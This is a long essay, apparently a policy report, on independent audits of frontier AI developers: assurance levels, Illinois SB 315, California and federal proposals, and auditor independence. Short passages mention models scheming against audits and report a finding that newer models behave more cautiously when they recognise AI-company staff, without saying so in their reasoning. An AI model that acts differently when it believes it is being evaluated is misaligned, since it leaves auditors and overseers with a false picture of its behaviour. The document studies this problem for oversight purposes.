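Level 3 auditors would watch major decisions as the company made them and could read internal messages about safety. Someone other than the audited company would have to pay them. Level 4 would use methods borrowed from arms control. Inspectors might take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and employees could earn a bounty for reporting hidden computing power. According to the proposal, governments may eventually need this level to verify an AI agreement between the United States and China.

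The level describes how confident the auditor is, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude at level 3 that a company's safeguards are very poor.

### The 12 of 100 at levels 1 and 2

In the earlier example, the developer reports only the lowest result from twenty runs, 12 out of 100, for a model whose average is at the threshold of 20.

A level 1 auditor would read the developer's account of the test and try some hacking tasks of its own. If the model did much better than the account suggested, the auditor would ask why. But it would have to take the developer's word for how many times the developer had run the test. A favorable conclusion would describe what the model did in the auditor's own tests and would add little to the credibility of the 12.

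At level 2, the auditor might run the same 100 tasks five more times. The average would probably fall between 16.5 and 23.5, which would show that the model was close to the threshold. This would give the auditor a reason to search the test logs and computing records for other runs, though it would not prove that the company had hidden anything. A random sample of the company's tests might not include this one, so the auditor should always repeat any test that decides whether the company needs stronger safeguards.

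A company that ran the other nineteen tests on a separate system and didn't disclose them could still fool a level 2 auditor. A level 3 auditor might miss them too, because level 3's accounting for computing power is meant to expose large training runs, not nineteen small runs of a hacking test. The auditor might find them in internal messages, but only level 4 is designed to detect secret jobs that small.

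### Why the authors start with levels 1 and 2

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all companies within about a year of the best models. Auditors can already do this work, and it provides more evidence than a company's claims alone. Brundage and colleagues want level 2 soon for the leading developers, whose mistakes could do the most harm. Their illustrative definition of a leading developer is a company that has built a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. They don't specify which companies should eventually need levels 3 and 4.

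The first obstacle to the higher levels is completeness. An auditor would have to show, for example, that no employee had carried a model out of a data center on a USB stick. The auditor may also have to allow for deception by the models. In January the authors thought models were at least a few months away from being capable of very sophisticated scheming against an audit.

Secrecy is another obstacle, because the records an auditor most needs are often the ones a rival or thief would most want. Companies could divide the secrets among several vetted auditors. Software can let a developer and a tester work together without revealing their secrets to each other, but Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had tried this only on small systems not in commercial use.

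High assurance also requires constant monitoring, since a company can switch off a safeguard in seconds. One possible tool is a data diode, a one-way link that could send a small, agreed signal out of a data center without letting anyone send commands in. Researchers are working on several of these problems. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 people attended a May 2026 meeting on them. Brundage and colleagues guessed that level 3 might be feasible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if serious investment began soon.

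### Audits since January 2026

The proposal counts METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic among the first level 1 audits. AVERI doesn't aim to become a regular auditor, but Brundage mentions plans for pilot audits in *The Launch of AVERI*.

Later work by other groups doesn't fit neatly into one level. For its autumn assessment of Anthropic, METR had the interviews and internal records of level 2, but it had no access to the unreleased models and studied only how fast research was progressing. Transluce can read raw transcripts and use an unreleased OpenAI model, but its review is as short as a level 1 audit. The six METR employees with staff-like access at Anthropic resemble the embedded auditors proposed for level 3, except that a level 3 auditor could examine anything it thought relevant.

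None of this work covers all four kinds of risk across a company. The authors expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it, but nobody appears to have published a full level 2 audit by early December.

### What the developers' industry body supports

The Frontier Model Forum took a more cautious position in August 2025. It supports outside assessment "where appropriate", to complement a developer's internal work rather than replace it. Assessors can check the developer by confirming its results or testing its claims with different methods. They can also contribute expertise that the developer lacks, though this is not a check on the developer.

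Under the Forum's approach, developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how much to show them. The Forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from a danger threshold. A mistakenly low score could then also reduce outside scrutiny, as it could with tiers set by a developer's own test. Brundage and colleagues would instead set a minimum level of audit for every leading developer and let auditors widen their inquiry if they found something worrying.

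The Forum is cautious because repeating tests uses a lot of time and computing power, and an exact repeat may expose trade secrets. It also wants assessors to receive only the information they need. That protects the developer, but an auditor looking for unreported tests can't know in advance which records it will need.

In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The pledge is voluntary and has no deadline for completing the audits.

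### Audit departments inside AI companies

An internal audit department checks whether a company's controls work and reports to the board instead of to the managers who run them. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that AI developers need one partly because dangerous abilities can emerge without anyone noticing. He also warned that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on how well individual auditors spot bad practices.

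Gomez and colleagues compare audit departments staffed by employees, departments run by an outside firm, and a mixture of the two. They favor a permanent head of audit inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. Employees could handle the most sensitive records while the specialists checked technical work. Audits would be annual, with rapid reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happened. Reviewing policies alone would not be enough. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had documented procedures for handling risks and incidents but had left known security flaws unpatched.

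Internal auditors could help find unreported test runs. They are at the company all year and know which systems the staff use, so they could compare the list of computing jobs with the run logs every month. An outside auditor could then check some of those comparisons. However, Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal audit independent enough to provide credible assurance on its own.

According to Stan, the six companies in the White House agreement have also promised that by the end of December they will form internal teams to monitor model safety. They aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by the end of January. A monitoring team may not qualify as an internal audit department, because if it designs or operates the safeguards, someone else needs to check them.

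### Who would do the work?

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't check the work of a role it has no expert in. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* also reports Chiodo's view that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors mainly need access to people.

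The embedded assessments of 2026 give some idea of the cost of an audit. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, Apollo's four months at OpenAI come to about $600,000 in staff time, and METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic to about $160,000. Both projects were narrow. The proposal estimates that a level 2 audit would cost $1 million, which would pay for a little over three years of one specialist's time. That seems low for an audit of a whole company. The proposal describes its estimates as very uncertain.

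If each of the six companies in the White House agreement needed ten full-time auditors, the total would be 60 people, at a cost of $18 million a year. METR's recent funding commitments alone would cover that for almost four years, so qualified people are probably scarcer than money. Not every group is so well funded. AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for a staff of 14, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

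Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers and letting a lead auditor hire specialists from several organizations. Recent employees of a developer could do limited technical work on an audit but not lead it. Because many experts own shares in AI companies, lead auditors would be barred from holding shares in the company they audit, and everyone else would have to disclose theirs. Brundage and colleagues also worry that small audit groups will avoid the most dangerous systems for fear of lawsuits, so they propose limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice.

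### Auditing without settled standards

Existing laws generally require AI developers to have a safety policy but do not specify much of what it must contain. Without detailed rules like those for company accounts, an auditor would often have to judge a developer against the developer's own policy, so a company with a vague policy could pass more easily than one that had made strict promises.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out a similar gap in the White House agreement. It doesn't define who counts as an auditor or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise while undergoing very different amounts of scrutiny. Her firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from rules that favored accredited firms, but her objection is sound.

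Brundage and colleagues reply that auditors can add criteria written by experts where no standard exists, and that the goals of an audit can stay fixed while the methods change. This gives auditors a lot of discretion, and a company could shop around for a lenient one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, which could make it harder for developers to choose a friendly one.

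### Old opinions and false comfort

Test methods can stop working between one audit and the next. In August 2026, Transluce reported that models behaved differently depending on who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with people they identified as employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognized the person, but Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that newer ones no longer did. An auditor might therefore see better behavior than a criminal would, with less warning that the test was misleading.

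Brundage and colleagues propose keeping audits current by reviewing slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, checking each major release or incident separately, and monitoring public products continuously. An audit opinion would lapse automatically when an important assumption behind it stopped being true, so readers would at least know not to rely on it. But there is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new audit, and a strict rule could keep scarce auditors permanently busy with minor updates.

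Even a current opinion may reassure people too much. Desai warns that customers could mistake a favorable report on a few safeguards for an endorsement of the whole system. The proposal would require each report to state its assurance level, what the auditor left out and whether the company had refused access. This should help careful readers, but others may see only that a company passed a "level 2" audit and not realize that the auditor assumed the company was not actively deceiving it. Companies could also fix problems before publication, so the public would mostly see good results, much as investors mostly see clean opinions.

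An accurate report also does little good if the company ignores it. Miranda Bogen, who formerly led responsible-AI work at Meta, wants audits that can change how companies behave, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Brundage and colleagues hope insurers will offer better terms to businesses that use audited models, and they want governments to require audits before buying AI for health care or defense. These incentives would put little pressure on a developer that keeps its best models for internal use, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues also consider making audits compulsory.

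## Illinois's audit law and other government plans

Illinois will require the largest AI developers to undergo outside audits starting in 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed the requirement, Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), on July 6, 2026, and it is the first US state law of its kind. The auditor will check whether a developer follows the safety policy it wrote for itself. The law doesn't require anyone to repeat the developer's tests, and the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Most other government plans also let the developer choose the auditor, although a California bill from December 2026 would give that choice to the state.

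### Which developers need an audit

SB 315 passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Pritzker signed it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, counting any later retraining. The developer of such a model needs a yearly audit if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue is an odd test, because a start-up that had raised $10 billion but had only $400 million in revenue would be exempt from the audit even if it had the most capable model in the world.

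From January 1, 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a policy for handling catastrophic risks. Under the act, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

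The framework must explain how the developer sets danger thresholds, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in.

### What the auditor checks

The audit covers only Section 10 of the act, which requires a developer to follow its framework, publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The section also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

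The statute's wording supports the reading in DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) that the audit covers only some of a developer's duties under the act, although Levi and colleagues describe it as covering all of them. The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours is in a different section. An auditor might learn of an unreported incident while checking how the developer responds to incidents, but wouldn't have to look for one.

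The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. DLA Piper notes that the act doesn't define internal controls. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) suggests examples such as a chief AI safety officer, oversight by a board committee and written procedures for escalating incidents. Besides these controls over management, an auditor could examine whether the developer's systems log every test run automatically, but the act doesn't require it.

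The auditor's signed report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and list the methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The act doesn't specify whether the audit must provide reasonable or limited assurance, and it doesn't define materiality. It requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which barely exist for AI safety policies. Two auditors could therefore both conclude that a developer had substantially complied, one after months of work and the other after two weeks.

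### The 12 of 100 in Illinois

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run the 100 hacking tasks on each new model and to add safeguards if the model solves 20 or more. The developer reports that the model solved 12. The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for its work, which should include the log of that run. The auditor would probably confirm that the developer ran the test on the right model and that 12 is below the threshold. It wouldn't have to re-run the test, judge whether the tasks resemble real attacks, or ask how many other runs there were.

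If the 12 was the lowest of twenty runs, a developer that had promised in its framework to report the average of all its runs would have broken its promise, but one that had promised only to "test before release" would have kept it. The act penalizes developers that break their own frameworks, which strengthens the incentive to keep promises vague.

The ban on misleading statements could help here. A developer that published the 12 knowing that most other runs had reached 20 has arguably misled the public, whatever its framework promised. The auditor would have to consider this because the ban is in Section 10. However, the act exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, and a developer could argue that it thought the other runs were faulty.

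A developer can also change the threshold. If a new model solved 22 tasks, the developer could raise the threshold to 30 and publish the new framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The auditor could then truthfully report that the developer had followed its framework. Readers would at least see the change and could judge it. In the EU's carbon market, by contrast, a regulator has to approve significant changes in advance.

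Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires a real one. This is sensible for a company that wants to fix problems early. But the act doesn't require developers to disclose trial audits, so a company could privately try several firms and hire the most lenient one for the official report.

### Independence and access

The developer and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's results. The act has no rule like the EU's on rotating lead auditors. It also has no express ban, like Sarbanes-Oxley's for financial auditors, on selling other services to the developer being audited. A developer that dislikes one year's report can hire a different auditor the next year.

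The act also doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether METR's free access to AI companies' models would count as one. This matters because there are few candidates for auditor. Latham & Watkins expects traditional auditors to lack expertise in AI safety, and AI safety researchers to lack formal audit experience or the independence the act demands. It suggests that firms experienced in SOC 2 work could develop AI safety expertise before 2028.

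The auditor can see the unredacted version of everything the developer publishes under the act, but the developer can ban note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. These restrictions make sense for a description of how to steal a model, but they would seriously hinder an auditor trying to match thousands of computing jobs with run logs, which is hard to do from memory. The act has no process for settling disputes about what is reasonably necessary, though an auditor could report that the developer had refused a request.

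### What the state and the public see

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer decides what to redact, and may do so to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow. The act doesn't require the auditor to check the redactions, which METR did in its sabotage reviews of Anthropic.

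DLA Piper notes that the act gives the state no explicit right to the unredacted report. If state officials request the report, they get it "with redactions". Yet the act exempts from public-records requests any unredacted report "in the possession of" the state, so its drafters evidently expected officials to have some. The attorney general could perhaps obtain one by suing the developer. But prosecutors usually need grounds for suspicion before they sue, and the developer may have redacted those grounds from the report.

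The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. This is one of the act's better provisions, because it preserves the auditor's conclusions for later investigators. But the act sets no similar period for run logs, so a developer could keep the report and delete the records needed to check it.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act, through a civil suit. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales. Even if exposure were certain, a $3 million penalty would not deter a developer that could earn an extra $50 million by hiding a high test score. Bad publicity or the risk that an employee talks might deter it. The act protects employees who handle the risk of serious incidents if they report violations to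 the state. Unlike the False Claims Act, it does not let them sue on the state's behalf or keep a share of the penalty.

A developer may eventually be able to substitute a federal audit for the Illinois one. If Congress or a federal agency adopts equivalent or stricter rules, Illinois can accept compliance with those rules instead. The federal rules would have to include audits of incident reporting, even though the Illinois audit doesn't cover it.

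### The audits California and New York dropped

Illinois borrowed most of SB 315 from two earlier laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but neither requires an audit. Both laws require a developer to describe how it uses outsiders to assess risk, and it can comply with a modest promise.

In 2024, California's legislature passed a broader bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it applied strict standards to large models without adequately considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The veto therefore wasn't mainly about audits. Advocates then pushed for audits in both of the later laws, but neither law kept the requirement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

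The sponsors most likely gave up audits to reduce industry opposition and get a governor's signature. There were also few qualified auditors in 2025, and little public evidence of what an audit of a developer would look like. By the time Illinois voted in May 2026, METR had published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which may have made audits easier to defend. Illinois also delayed the audits until 2028, which gives auditors about a year and a half to prepare.

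### Regulatory markets and private verifiers

Many of the newer plans rely on independent verification organizations, private bodies that a government licenses to check AI companies. The idea draws on a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, for what she calls regulatory markets. As AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes it, the government sets the level of safety it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete for their business, and the government holds the regulators accountable for the results.

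Supporters argue that legislators know less about AI than developers do, and that detailed rules would be out of date before they took effect. A private regulator could hire specialists and change its tests every month. Competition should also reward regulators that find cheaper or better ways to reach the government's target.

The nonprofit Fathom has turned a version of Hadfield's proposal into model legislation under which companies volunteer for verification. This is an important change, because a developer that expects to fail can opt out. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, companies take part to earn "a trusted signal" and greater legal clarity. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, by a member of Fathom, compares verification to an independent crash test of the product and contrasts it with an audit of whether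 a company kept its word. Illinois chose the audit, which is the weaker option by that standard.

Hadfield's proposal depends on the government being able to tell whether a private regulator is achieving the target. The government could count common harms, but catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose careful regulators would keep each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe at 0.1% a year, and careless ones would let it rise to 1%. With six developers under careless regulators, there would still be about a 74% chance of five years without a catastrophe. The government would probably see no difference until a catastrophe happened, so it would have to judge the regulators' work directly, for instance by repeating some of their tests.

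### Where the other plans stand

California now has rules for auditors but no requirement that AI developers hire one. Newsom signed two bills on September 9, 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates a framework for verification organizations, and AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors. A state agency will convene working groups to write the standards, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may audit a company's controls for compliance with state law. OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian standard.

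A much stronger proposal followed in California within three months. On November 18, Governor Newsom's office announced plans for mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes AB 1, a bill introduced on December 7. The state would assign evaluators to work inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Because the threshold is based on spending, a well-funded start-up with little revenue could not escape the rules as it could in Illinois. Developers would have to assess models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before release, and the state could issue emergency orders to contain an incident.

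Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses AB 1 and expects it to pass in similar form. He reports that California's attorney general is a co-sponsor and that the bill would lower the computing threshold to 10^25 calculations. The legislature could still drop the evaluators from the bill, as it dropped audits from SB 53.

Virginia's legislature told a state commission to study the licensing of verification organizations, and the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. Connecticut has a pilot program in which the state can approve up to five verification organizations. According to AI Frontiers, their certificates would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully shield it from liability.

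In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organizations, which would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The same article describes two rival proposals. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Congress had passed none of the three by early December.

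The six companies in the White House accord will write their own minimum internal standards for safety controls. They have until December 31, 2026, to hire auditors, but Stan reports that the standards are not due until a month later. The auditors may therefore start work before they know what they are supposed to check.

Europe puts more emphasis on independent testing. The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but following it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their most capable models, unless a model is no riskier than one they have already assessed or they cannot find a qualified evaluator after a proper search. They also agree to give the Commission's AI Office unredacted copies of their frameworks and model reports.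 Illinois officials have no explicit right to see unredacted versions of such documents.

The United Kingdom's plan focuses on the supply of auditors and does not require developers to hire them. In its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics for the profession, describe the skills auditors need and work out what information they should see. It also promised an £11 million fund for new auditing methods.

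| Plan | Who sets the criteria | Who picks the outsider | Who sees the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | The developer, on topics the act lists | The developer | The auditor; the state and public get a redacted report |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (law) | A state agency, with working groups | The company, from a state registry | Still to be settled |
| California AB 1 (bill) | The state and the developer's framework | The state | Evaluators inside the company |
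| Virginia (study) | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | No binding federal standards | The developer, from licensed organizations | The verifier, which reports to federal overseers |
| White House accord (pledge) | Each company | Each company | Not specified |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The developer, within the code's rules | The developer | The evaluator; the AI Office gets unredacted reports |
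| UK roadmap (plan) | A consortium, for auditors only | The company | Access guidelines planned |

### Referees on the developer's payroll

AI Frontiers objects to verification organizations because developers would typically choose and pay them. A strict organization could lose customers to a lenient one. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) supporting the FRONTIER Act points out that public companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. But they do choose their auditors, as Enron and Wirecard did.

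A legal reward for certification could make the problem worse. If a certificate from any licensed organization gives a developer the same protection in court, the developer gains no extra legal protection by choosing a demanding organization. A developer that wants to impress customers might still pay for a tougher examination, but only if customers can tell the certificates apart, and few of them could judge a hacking test.

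The Transparency Coalition replies that auditors stake their reputations on their work and that a single fraud can destroy a firm. But that threat didn't keep Arthur Andersen strict with Enron. A better reply is that the government can revoke a verifier's license. A verifier might accept losing one angry customer if being lenient could mean losing them all. But the threat of revocation works only if someone inspects verifiers' work often enough to catch the lenient ones, and if the government is willing to close one of perhaps five organizations that can do the job.

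Fathom also points out that its model separates the company that builds an AI system, the organization that tests it and the government that sets the standard. That separation would be an improvement on Illinois's law, under which the developer writes much of the standard. It doesn't answer the complaint about payment, though, because the developer would still pay the tester.

### Insurers with their own money at stake

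AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that believes a false safety claim charges too little and may have to pay for the damage. Suppose it sells a developer $500 million of cover and estimates a 1% chance of a full claim each year, for an expected annual cost of $5 million. If the developer has hidden a dangerous test result and the true chance is 3%, the expected cost is $15 million, so the insurer is undercharging by about $10 million a year. If it thought there was a one-in-five chance of such a mistake, it would gain by paying $1 million for an audit that was sure to find it. The insurer would also have a strong reason to choose a strict auditor.

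But the insurer cares only about losses up to the policy's limit. This insurer would pay 1% of the damage from a $50 billion catastrophe. Insurers would also compete on price, and one that barely checked its customers could collect premiums for many years before a disaster exposed it, by which time its managers might have retired.

There may also be too few willing insurers. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers lack the data on past losses they need to set prices. It recommends a public database of AI incidents and, for catastrophic losses that private insurers can't absorb, federal support similar to the US system for nuclear accidents. Federal support would make cover available but weaken insurers' incentive to check developers, since taxpayers would bear part of the largest losses. CSIS also wants governments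 to license verification organizations, which suggests insurers would rely on verifiers rather than replace them.

### Taking the choice away from the developer

Developers could instead pay into a common fund that a regulator would use to hire and assign auditors. The best evidence for this is the experiment in Gujarat, which combined a similar arrangement with repeat readings. Illinois already has part of this system, because SB 315 makes large developers share the cost of administering the act. An amendment could add auditors' fees to those shared costs and let the state's emergency management agency assign the auditors.

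To assign auditors, the agency would have to know which ones were competent. A developer choosing its own auditor understands its systems, though it may use that knowledge to pick someone who will miss the problem. The state might assign an auditor that had never worked with a model's chain of thought or a sandbox. As a compromise, the agency could approve a short list of qualified auditors for each developer and then draw one at random. If one of three auditors on the list was friendly to the developer, the developer would get that auditor only a third of the time.

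California's AB 1 goes further by having the state assign evaluators who would work inside the company. They would be harder to dismiss than METR is at Anthropic, and they wouldn't need the developer's goodwill to get their next assignment. But they could come to depend on the state. A governor could assign lenient evaluators to attract AI companies, or hostile ones during a public dispute with a developer. Fixed terms and published reasons for each assignment would make either kind of assignment harder.

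Even a fully independent auditor could comply with the Illinois law without asking about the other nineteen runs, because changing who hires the auditor would not change what the law requires it to check. Illinois could fix this with a short amendment requiring developers to log every run of any test used to decide a model's danger level, and requiring auditors to look for runs missing from the log.
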